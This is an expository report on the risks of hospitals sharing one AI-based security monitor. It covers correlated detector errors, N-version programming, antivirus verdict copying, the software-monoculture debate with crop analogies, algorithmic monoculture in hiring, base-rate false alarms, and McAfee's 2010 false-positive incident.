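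Choosing a second detector only because it is different may also do little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used readings of the internal activity of 15 openly available models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two detectors that each make many mistakes will often make the same ones by chance, so a second detector has to be accurate as well as different.

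### When the training data lacks the attack

Models can share blind spots when none of them has seen the relevant data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a supplier with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Their answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from randomness in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Cohen and colleagues show that training several models can reduce the chance that all of them make such an error, if the training method is *replicable*. With its random choices fixed, a replicable method nearly always gives the same verdict on a given case even when it trains on a different sample of data. Let *q* be the probability that one model errs on the case, and *r* the probability that two samples lead to different verdicts.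 If the supplier trains *k* models on one sample with fresh random choices each time, the chance that all of them err is at most (2*q* + √*r*)^*k*, provided that *q* is below one half and the sample is not an unlucky one. With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.01, the bound is 20% for one model and 0.8% for three. The sample is unlucky with probability at most √*r*, or 10% here, and in that case the bound may not hold.

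Other errors occur because the training sample contains no examples of a case, and adding models cannot fix them. Suppose one record in 10,000 comes from a particular attack method. A training set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on that set may then miss the method. The supplier needs about 4.6 times as much data to cut that chance to 1%, and about 6.9 times as much to cut it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that a data requirement of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

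This partly supports using a shared monitor. Pooling the records of 200 hospitals provides far more than seven times as much data, so an attack that has already occurred at some of them is unlikely to be missing from the pooled data. Pooling doesn't help with attacks that have not yet occurred anywhere. The theory also assumes that future cases resemble the training data, but attackers change their methods to avoid resembling it.

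Cohen and colleagues suggest that a supplier with limited data split it and train a separate model on each part. If each of two models has a probability *q* of erring on a case, both err with probability *q*², because their samples are independent. Each model is somewhat weaker because it learns from less data. But in an idealized setting where a perfect rule exists, the guarantee against both models erring is better than the guarantee against error for one model trained on all the data. A supplier could do this without adding members or outside data.

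### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, long before language models, some engineers proposed writing several versions of a critical program, running them side by side and letting the majority decide. The method is very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests.

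Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

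Each fault that Knight and Leveson identified as common appeared in programs from both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made the same mistakes there, without copying each other. Jo and colleagues attribute this kind of coincidence to difficulty. Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing the result because they tested only one small program. They also wrote that several versions might still be worth having if engineers stopped assuming that the versions failed independently.

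A repetition with AI programmers supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding systems, which ran models from several companies, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. There were 429 joint failures on a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, including programs written by different companies' models and in different programming languages.

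Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The single-program average is somewhat misleading, because more than half of those failures came from one very poor program that any two better ones can outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the faults found in only one program but not the shared ones, and a hospital with several detectors should expect the same.

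### How verdicts spread by copying

Suppliers can also err together because one adopts another's verdict. VirusTotal, a public malware collection, runs each file through many companies' antivirus engines and displays the results. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), on the antivirus company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, describes an experiment that ESET's Russian rival Kaspersky ran that year. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, deliberately labeled ten of them as malicious in its own product, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging files that Kaspersky had falsely labeled, though several flagged only one or two.

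Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that it wanted to draw attention to companies that block a file because others have, without examining what it does. In 2015, former employees alleged that the company had gone further and tricked rivals into flagging legitimate files, according to a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News. Kaspersky denied this and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform as malicious.

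A simple model shows how much correlation copying creates. Suppose that for each file a supplier copies the verdict of one common source with probability *c*, and otherwise reaches its own verdict independently, with the same chance of error as the source. Two suppliers' errors are linked only when both copy, which happens with probability *c*², so the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is *c*². If ten suppliers each copy half the time, *ρ* is 0.25 and the ten are worth about three independent suppliers.

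Copying also spreads correct verdicts, which is what members want from a shared monitor's warnings. But an analyst cannot tell a copied verdict from an independent one, so a buyer should ask each supplier which verdicts it produces itself and which it imports.

### Testing two detectors for joint errors

A hospital group, regulator or auditor can measure joint errors directly. The first step is to list what the two detectors share: the underlying AI model, training data, threat feeds, rule sets, the endpoint agent that collects telemetry, and the cloud service that delivers updates. A supplier may not disclose everything, and some links are hard to find. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

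The tester then runs both detectors on the same labeled cases and counts attacks and harmless activity separately. Neither detector may have access to the other's verdicts during the test, because it could copy them. The labels must come from a source other than the detectors, such as staged attacks or completed investigations. If one detector's past alerts supplied the labels, the test would contain none of the attacks it missed.

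Suppose the test includes 1,000 attacks, with these results:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| **A misses** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Adding B to A reduces the misses from 100 to 30. To see how far this falls short of independence, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two detectors' miss rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate of joint error as

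*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the joint miss rate expected by chance alone, here 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or five attacks. The remaining 25 joint misses imply a correlation of 0.38. B missed 50 attacks, so the two could have missed at most 50 together, if A had also missed all of those.

The tester should also state the baseline before seeing the results. If the detectors' errors were independent, their overall miss rates would give five joint misses. But suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attacks used only legitimate Windows programs such as mshta.exe, and that A missed 90 of these and B missed 45. Of the other 800, A missed 10 and B missed 5. If errors were independent within each group, there would be about 20 joint misses among the hard attacks and almost none among the rest. The 30 joint misses are six times the first baseline but only one and a half times the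 second, so most of the overlap comes from a type of attack that is hard for both detectors. The tester should define the hard group by how the attacks work. If it were defined as whatever the detectors missed, any blind spot they share would be counted as difficulty, as happened in the analysis of OpenAI's models.

Jo and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several reasonable baselines and explaining any differences. The tester should also report how uncertain the count is, because joint errors are rare. When Chen tested 18 models on 63 programming problems, all the models failed on five, or 7.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 17.6%. Measuring joint false positives takes an even larger test. If each of two detectors wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, the tester will need many millions of harmless events to see how often both flag the same one.

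The same method can show how far errors coincide among organizations that share a monitor. The tester replays the same cases under several hospitals' settings and records which hospitals miss each attack. The errors may be far from completely correlated, because hospitals collect different telemetry and choose different sensitivity levels.

No such test can establish how two detectors will do against a new attack, because somebody has already caught or invented every labeled attack, so the set cannot include one that all existing methods miss. Ordinary testing also cannot measure very rare joint failures. To be 95% confident that a monitor's chance of blindness is below 2%, an auditor would need about 150 varied campaigns without such a failure, and would still have to assume that future campaigns resemble past ones. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about software that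 must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions of such software fail independently.

Attackers also choose their methods. A joint miss rate of 3% applies to attacks drawn at random from the test set, but a criminal group with copies of both products can try variations until it finds one that both miss. A tester can best approximate such an attacker by freezing both detectors on a certain date and scoring them only on attacks that first appeared afterwards.

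## Choosing between one monitor and several: the monoculture argument

If a shared monitor can make all 200 hospitals fail together, the obvious remedy is to spread them over several monitors. Computer security researchers have argued for this kind of diversity since the late 1990s. They took the idea from farming, where researchers have tested it in field experiments.

### What uniform crops show

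In the 1840s, Irish farmers relied heavily on one variety of potato. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of other potatoes, so the plants were nearly identical genetically, and between 1845 and 1849 a rot destroyed much of the crop. About a million people died. The same rot ruined potatoes elsewhere in Europe, but far fewer people starved there because fewer lived mainly on potatoes. The disaster came from dependence on the crop as well as from its uniformity.

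The uniformity behind the American corn epidemic of 1970 was harder to see. The crop looked diverse because farmers grew many different hybrids, but most of these shared one inherited trait. The trait stopped the plants from making pollen, which saved seed companies the work of removing the tassels by hand. Southern corn leaf blight had been a mild disease until a new strain of the fungus that causes it produced a toxin especially harmful to plants with this trait. The new strain destroyed more than 15% of the national crop. Rival security products that run on the same AI model have the same kind of hidden uniformity.

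Neither disaster shows how much of the crop planting a mix of varieties would have saved. Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, measured the benefit of mixing rice varieties in Yunnan Province, China, to control rice blast, a fungal disease spread by airborne spores. They and local farmers planted mixtures in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept control plots of single varieties. Varieties susceptible to blast yielded 89% more when they grew among resistant ones than when they grew alone, and blast on them was 94% less severe.

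Those figures describe the susceptible varieties, which gained the most. In a follow-up study, *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (2005), Zhu, Fang and colleagues sowed a row of susceptible sticky rice after every fourth row of a more resistant hybrid. Blast fell by more than 90% on the sticky rice but by only 30 to 40% on the hybrid. Part of the gain came from drier air, a benefit that a mix of security products doesn't have. The sticky rice stood 35 to 40 centimeters taller than its neighbors, and the air around it was saturated at eight in the morning on about 2 days in the mixture, compared with 20 days in uniform plots.

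### When mixing protects a crop

Mundt (2002), in *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management*, concluded that mixtures of crop varieties work well against several diseases of small grains. They work best when each strain of the disease can infect some varieties and not others, when farmers mix the varieties finely, and when the disease spreads widely and passes through many generations in a season. Many spores in each generation then land on plants they cannot infect, which slows the epidemic but does not eliminate it.

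Mixtures can also fail. In the wheat trial described in *Mix and manage*, mixing varieties reduced blast but tended to increase another leaf disease. Mixtures also have to be changed as the disease evolves. In 2005, growers in Niigata, Japan, planted 94,000 hectares with a mixture of blast-resistant lines of one popular rice. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program's managers changed the seed mixture as they detected new strains of blast.

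By analogy, a mix of monitors should slow malicious software that spreads from one hospital to the next, provided that whatever gets past one monitor usually fails against another. It should do less against a criminal group that attacks each hospital directly, because the group can try another hospital after a failure, whereas a spore that lands on a resistant plant is lost.

### The 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance

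In September 2003, seven security specialists applied the monoculture argument to Microsoft in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control system, which a government can protect by concentrating money and skilled people on it. The other is a *cascade failure*, in which each infected computer attacks others. The NIMDA and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws.

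Redundancy, the usual engineering protection against breakdowns, does not stop a cascade. A spare generator is useful because two generators rarely break by chance at the same time, but an attack that exploits a flaw in one computer will also work on a spare with the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only diversity would help, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

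The publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's market power, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Their diagnosis was sound, but their own evidence shows a weakness in the remedy, a 50% cap. They noted that NIMDA could spread through any of five separate flaws. An attacker who can combine five flaws in one company's software can also combine flaws from two companies' software, and the cap then gives much less protection.

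The cap may also have been too loose. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer cited simulations by Sean Gorman of George Mason University in which the danger rose sharply once 43% of the communicating computers ran one platform. A simple calculation shows why a threshold can exist. Suppose an infected computer reaches 2.5 others before somebody cleans it, and infects only those with the same software. If the software's share is *s*, each infection causes 2.5*s* new ones, so the outbreak grows only when *s* is above 40%.

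A shared monitor belongs to both categories in the 2003 report. It is a unique target that experts can guard closely, and it connects to many thousands of identical endpoint agents. Unlike a worm, a faulty update goes straight from the supplier to every member and doesn't need to spread from machine to machine, so there is no market share below which it dies out. A cap on market share would reduce the damage only in proportion. A supplier with 40% of the 200 hospitals could still disable 80 of them at once.

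### Replies to the report

In 2004, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the economics of a "monoculture penalty" on the blog Freedom to Tinker. Popular software gets infected more often because it is a more attractive target and because an infection spreads to new victims more easily. Buyers who know this have a reason to prefer less common products, so the market may correct itself. It may also be efficient for everyone to accept the penalty if the benefits of compatibility outweigh it.

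Felten's main doubt about this good outcome was that each buyer of the popular product raises the penalty for all its other users and pays nothing for doing so. Hospitals that join a shared monitor also benefit one another, since any of them may be the one to detect an attack and set off a warning. In the early-warning model, where the hospitals share warnings instantly, an eleventh hospital joining a group of ten spares the others about 0.25 breaches per campaign. The 201st spares the other 200 together only 0.02. As the group grows, each new member helps the others less, and the group becomes a more valuable target.

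In the printed exchange *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith objected to the cost of diversity. He pointed out that an airline standardizes its fleet to make it cheaper to buy, run and repair, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them. He also argued that computer systems already had diversity where they needed it, in their antivirus software, firewalls and other defenses.

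By 2005, Geer was describing a choice between embracing monoculture, because identical machines let an organization manage risk consistently, and avoiding it, so that some machines survive. Two years later, in acmqueue's *The Evolution of Security*, he used honeybees as an example of a middle course. A queen mates with about twelve males on average, although each mating flight puts her and the colony at risk. In an experiment he cited, colonies with several fathers became infected as often as colonies with one, but more of their workers survived and the outcomes varied less. Geer admitted that the comparison was speculative.

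Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, reconsidered it in 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still thought monoculture was dangerous but found three flaws in the analogy with crops. First, computers with the same operating system are much less alike than cloned potatoes because they have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two configured by less skilled staff. Third, two or three products provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and a network that mixes them is open to attacks on any of them.

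The first of these points is an argument against a shared monitor. Aucsmith and Schneier both relied on the variety of security products to protect computers that were otherwise the same. When 200 hospitals replace their different antivirus programs with one monitor, they lose much of the variety that made a Windows monoculture tolerable.

Whether Schneier is right that two monitors are little better than one depends on what the hospitals want to avoid. In the earlier example, two suppliers each serve 100 hospitals and independently miss 5% of campaigns. Compared with one such supplier for all 200, they lower the chance that every hospital is exposed from 5% to 0.25%, but raise the chance that at least some are from 5% to 9.75%. This is worthwhile if patients can go to a hospital that still works. But if the two monitors' errors are as correlated as those of the leading language models that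 Hossain and colleagues tested (0.56), the chance that all 200 are exposed is still 2.9%.

### Three classes of attack

In October 2007, the US Air Force was planning to give all its new desktop computers nearly identical software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University organized a workshop on whether this was safe, with 18 speakers from industry and universities. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three classes by who introduced the weakness.

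| Class | Where the weakness comes from | Effect of uniform software | Equivalent in a shared monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Bad settings or unsafe software that a user or administrator installed | Helps the defender | A hospital has set up its protection badly |
| Technology attack | A mistake by the software's builder | Helps the attacker | The detection model has a blind spot, or the agent has a flaw |
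| Trust attack | A designer's assumption that some computer or user is trustworthy | Depends on how much the machines trust one another | Machines obey any command that seems to come from the monitor |

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks because experts can prepare one set of settings carefully. Suppose each of 200 hospitals, working alone, has a 10% chance of leaving a serious gap, so that about 20 are exposed. If the supplier's standard settings have a 1% chance of a serious gap, the expected number exposed falls to two, but a gap in those settings would expose all 200 hospitals. Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common class and advised the Air Force to go ahead, though they had no data on how common each class was. The same advice probably suits a small hospital that now relies on default settings nobody has reviewed.

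A monoculture does harm through technology attacks, because an attacker who finds a blind spot in one product can reuse it against all the product's customers. Birman and Schneider expected attackers to turn to technology attacks as configurations improved. Their remedy was *artificial diversity*, in which each computer runs the same program with a different internal arrangement, for example with data placed at random locations in memory. An attack that depends on the exact arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This protects secrets better than it protects service, because a crashed computer is out of use.

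A monitor's supplier could give organizations differently trained models, so that an attacker who has studied one learns less about the others. This works only if the models have different blind spots, and models trained on the same data tend to share blind spots because they lack the same examples.

Diversity can make trust attacks easier. If the machines in a network trust one another, an attacker needs to take over only one of them, and a mixed network has more kinds of flaws to choose from. Similarly, if a hospital gives two monitors the power to isolate computers, they will miss fewer attacks than one would, but an intruder can misuse whichever is easier to break into. Uniformity doesn't solve the problem, because identical machines can also trust one another too much. Birman and Schneider recommended reducing trust by giving each part of a network only the permissions it needs. A second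 monitor that can read telemetry but cannot issue commands would improve detection without adding another way to shut a hospital down.

### Simulating a mixed network

In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) tested the benefits of software diversity by simulating attacks on a network of 2,003 computers, each running an operating system, libraries and applications. An attacker broke in, gained control of some machines and moved on to others. The researchers measured the share of applications and operating systems compromised, averaged over 100 runs.

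Diversity did not always help. When half the computers switched to an operating system twice as likely to contain a flaw, the share of applications the attacker took over rose from 36.9% to 45.1%. In another test, the share fell from 40.8% to 38.9% when half the computers switched to a browser half as likely to be flawed. Ten versions of each program did no better on average than one version of the same quality. When the ten versions were twice as likely to be flawed as the single one, the damage was 1.5 times as great.

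As with correlated errors, uniformity changes how much the damage varies but not its average. If each version has a 20% chance of being flawed and the attacker can exploit every flaw, about 20% of the computers are exposed on average, whether there is one version or ten. With ten independent versions, the chance that all are flawed is about one in ten million, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 89%. In the simulations, as the attacker gained new abilities, damage jumped in the uniform network but rose smoothly in the mixed network.

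More versions did reduce the average damage when the attacker had a limited number of exploits. With two exploits for each program, the benefit began at more than ten versions and tapered off as the number grew. The value of diversity therefore depends on how hard it is to attack each additional product. If AI tools make it easy to find flaws in every monitor on the market, splitting the hospitals among five suppliers will protect them less than it would have a few years ago.

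The simulated network was not a copy of a real one, and its defenses only blocked attacks, so it did not include a monitor that learns from one victim and warns the rest. The main practical lesson for a hospital group is still that moving half the members to a clearly weaker monitor for diversity can leave them worse off on average. The group would have to decide whether avoiding a total failure is worth the worse average outcome.

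### When the better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

The arguments so far concern rare disasters, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without one. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgment or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

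A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates, one strong and two weak. A firm's own judgment ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. In both rankings, the strong candidate is otherwise equally likely to come second or third.

| Choice | Chance that each firm hires the strong candidate | Chance that one of them does |
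|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgment | 44% each | 88% |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 50.5% with the algorithm, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% each | 85% |

Each firm improves its own chances of a good hire by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Both then end up worse off than if neither had, because the firm that chooses second can only take the next name on the shared list. If it had its own list, it might spot a strong candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

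Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. A firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and it must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own judgment. At that point, a firm using its own judgment would do better if its rival did the same, because the rival would leave better candidates behind. The harm disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the example means ranking the strong candidate first more than 76% of the time.

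### One system made of many

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reviewed the objections to monoculture and concluded that they were overstated. Raghavan also coauthored the 2021 result. A common objection is that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected by every employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan replied that the number of jobs stays the same, so using one algorithm instead of many doesn't change how many people are unemployed, though it may change who they are.

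They took more seriously the objection that several independent judges gather more information than one, but a single system can contain several judges. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, with random error in each firm's estimate of a candidate. The firms either all used one shared estimate, each used their own, or all shared an *ensemble*, a combined system that here averaged their separate estimates. The ensemble chose the best candidates, separate judgments came close behind, and the single shared estimate did worst. Random errors tend to cancel out when averaged, so the average of 25 independent estimates typically has one-fifth the error of a single estimate.

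Hedden and Raghavan also argued that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cited a result that the best possible total benefit is at most twice what firms achieve when each freely chooses its own method. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound of this kind for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledged that building an ensemble may cost too much in practice and that several of their arguments depend on a fixed number of jobs.

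### What carries over from hiring to defense

Unlike jobs, breaches are not limited to a fixed number. One firm's hire takes a candidate away from the others, but a breach at one hospital does not prevent a breach at another, and all 200 can be breached in the same night. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would exclude more people when any number of decision-makers can make the same choice. Their reply about jobs therefore does not help a software company whose product every hospital blocks at once.

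For the same reason, the trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan found does not carry over directly. A hospital that correctly blocks an attack takes nothing from the hospital next door, so if all of them adopt a more accurate monitor, the average number of errors falls. But what is good for one organization can still differ from what is good for the group. Suppose the shared monitor stops 95% of campaigns before any breach and misses the other 5%. One hospital also keeps its own analysts, who have a 0.2 chance of noticing one of these missed campaigns and would warn the others immediately. If the criminals attack the hospitals one at a time in random order, the analysts prevent 0.01 breaches per campaign at their own hospital and a total of about one at the other 199. The hospital pays the whole cost and receives about a hundredth of the benefit, so it is likely to cut the analysts.

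The ensemble result partly applies here. Suppose an attacker can get past each of five detectors 30% of the time, independently. If each detector protects 40 hospitals, the attacker gets past the detectors at 60 hospitals on average. If one monitor runs all five detectors for all 200 hospitals and acts on any alarm, the attacker gets past it 0.24% of the time, or at about 0.5 hospitals on average. This is a strong argument for combining detectors, but false positives would be up to five times as frequent as with one detector. If the monitor acts only when at least three of the five detectors agree, the attacker succeeds 16% of the time, or at about 33 hospitals on average.

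These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, which is doubtful even before an attacker looks for a case that all of them get wrong. A job candidate can respond to a shared test by becoming better qualified, which is why Hedden and Raghavan doubted that one test always encourages cheating. Criminals can only evade the test, and if there is only one, they can put all their effort into evading it.

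An ensemble still has one operator. The five detectors may disagree about a file, but they receive updates through the same service and act through the same agent, so a bad update or a break-in at the supplier can defeat all five at once. An ensemble reduces the chance of a shared blind spot but does not address the other ways a monitor can fail all its members.

Hedden and Raghavan's most persuasive objection to monoculture applies well to monitors. They modeled people who repeatedly choose between options and learn only about the one they choose. If everyone shares the same information and picks whatever looks best, an option with a few unlucky early results may never be tried again. Separate groups made this mistake less often. A monitor learns in a similar way, because analysts investigate the events it flags and rarely look at the ones it dismisses. If it wrongly dismisses a type of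 attack, it may never receive the evidence that would correct it. Several monitors would dismiss different things, but a single monitor can gain much of the same benefit if analysts regularly investigate a random sample of the events it dismissed.

Competition between suppliers is a weaker safeguard in AI monitoring than in hiring. A firm soon finds out whether an overlooked candidate was good, but a hospital may go years without learning whether an unusual monitor would have caught what the popular one missed. The bounds on lost benefit are also based on the total quality of everyone's decisions, with no extra weight for failures that happen together.

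The hospitals could all keep the shared monitor while 20 of them also pay for independent analysts like those in the example, rather than choosing between one monitor for everyone and a different one for each. If the monitor missed a campaign, the criminals would then breach about 46 hospitals on average instead of 200. The other 180 hospitals would get most of this protection for free, so the group would have to share the cost. The arrangement fails if the criminals attack everyone at once, or if the analysts rely on the same detection content as the monitor.

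## How the monitor can halt legitimate work

Independent analysts protect the hospitals when the shared monitor misses an attack, but they help much less when it mistakes ordinary work for an attack and stops it. Some of these errors are unavoidable because harmless events outnumber attacks by millions to one.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the 200 hospitals together produce 10 million events a day, and one of these is an attack. The monitor catches an attack with probability 0.9 and wrongly flags one harmless event in a million. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

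share real = (base rate × detection rate) / [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

At 10 million events a day, the monitor raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and 10 false ones. About 8% of its alarms (0.9/10.9) are real, even though it judges 99.9999% of harmless events correctly.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
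|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 99% |

Even if the monitor caught every attack, the share of its alarms that are real would rise only from 8% to 9% at an attack rate of one in a million. To reach 99%, the threshold Microsoft sets for automatic isolation, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm every 110 days.

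Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument with a much smaller example, a site with a few dozen computers, 100,000 events a day and two attacks. If a detector caught both attacks and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, 2% would be right. In published tests of real detectors, Axelsson found several that raised false alarms 10 to 1,000 times as often as the one-in-100,000 target allowed. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do.

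Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson also cites security lore that the best time for an intruder to test an alarm system is during working hours, because guards who are used to false alarms are more likely to be lax about a real one.

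A second check greatly improves the odds because it reviews only the alarms, 8% of which are real, rather than all 10 million events. If an analyst or an AI agent keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90% of the remaining alarms are real. To do this, the second check must use different evidence from the first. Pooling also gives staff more practice in telling real alarms from false ones. A central team sees about 11 alarms a day, while a hospital using the same detector on its own would see a false alarm about every 20 days and catch a real attack about every seven months.

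### How one wrong verdict spreads

Ten false alarms a day are a nuisance. If the monitor isolates a computer each time, the hospitals lose the use of 10 of their 200,000 computers a day, or about one per hospital every 20 days.

Suppose a second monitor makes only one mistake in a year, classifying an update to a laboratory program as malware. The program runs on 20 computers in each of the 200 hospitals, so the monitor isolates 4,000 computers. The first monitor's ten scattered mistakes a day add up to 3,650 over the year, so the two monitors have almost the same false-positive rate per computer. If the supplier counts verdicts instead of computers, the second monitor looks excellent, with about 328 correct verdicts and one wrong one, a precision of 99.7%.

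The monitor can mistake the new version of the program for one that steals data. The file is new to every monitor, and the program's normal work includes opening thousands of patient records and contacting machines across the network, as a data-stealing program would. The supplier's cloud service stores the wrong verdict under the file's fingerprint and returns it to every computer that checks the file.

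Pooling data across organizations can then strengthen the mistake. In the AOMEI case, the same sequence of events at two unrelated organizations correctly pointed to a common source, but in the laboratory case the common source is an ordinary software release. If the monitor treats 200 hospitals as 200 independent pieces of evidence, its confidence rises each time another hospital installs the update, even though the installation provides no new evidence about the file.

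Automatic containment leaves people no time to notice a mistake. At QNET, Defender finished isolating a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. If the laboratory computers all install the update overnight and start it when the morning shift arrives, an analyst who needs ten minutes to check the first alert will finish after most of the 4,000 computers have been isolated. If the monitor needed an analyst's approval to isolate computers, the hospitals would still receive 4,000 alerts, but the laboratory would keep working.

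The harm now reaches computers the monitor never flagged. Blood analyzers still run, but they cannot send out their results. Emergency doctors phone the laboratory and wait. Pharmacists hold orders for drugs they cannot release without a recent kidney test. Surgeons postpone operations that may need matched blood.

Locked accounts can spread the stoppage further. Programs use accounts to sign in to one another, so if the monitor locks the account that the laboratory program uses to reach the patient records, every other program that shares it also stops. If the monitor locks an administrator's account, the person who could release the isolated computers may be unable to sign in. Even if someone did release them, the monitor would isolate them again until the supplier corrected the verdict.

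The monitor has now isolated 2% of each hospital's computers, and much of each hospital's work has stopped. A hospital could normally send urgent samples to the one across town, but that hospital's laboratory went down in the same hour.

### McAfee's signature of April 2010

The closest real case began on April 21, 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee sent its business customers a signature for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The signature also matched svchost.exe, a program Windows uses to run many of its services. The problem affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, a widely used version, according to a notice from the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, 2010). When McAfee's software tried to remove the supposed virus, the computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections (Krebs on Security, 2010).

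McAfee posted the file at 9 a.m. Eastern time and had withdrawn it by about 2 p.m., but by then it had disrupted hospitals, police forces and companies. According to a wire report that Fox News carried, about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. Kentucky's state police told officers to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

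McAfee said the fault affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. The company did not say how many computers were affected, and IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. A supplier can therefore report that a fault affected a very small share of its customers even when it led several hospitals in one small state to turn patients away.

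The damage took far longer to repair than to cause. Many companies distributed McAfee's updates through a central management tool, and DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that this tool appeared to have sped up the spread of the bad file. The tool could not repair the computers because they had lost their network connections, so technicians had to go from one machine to the next. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate of 30 minutes of manual work per computer. For 300,000 computers, that would be 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

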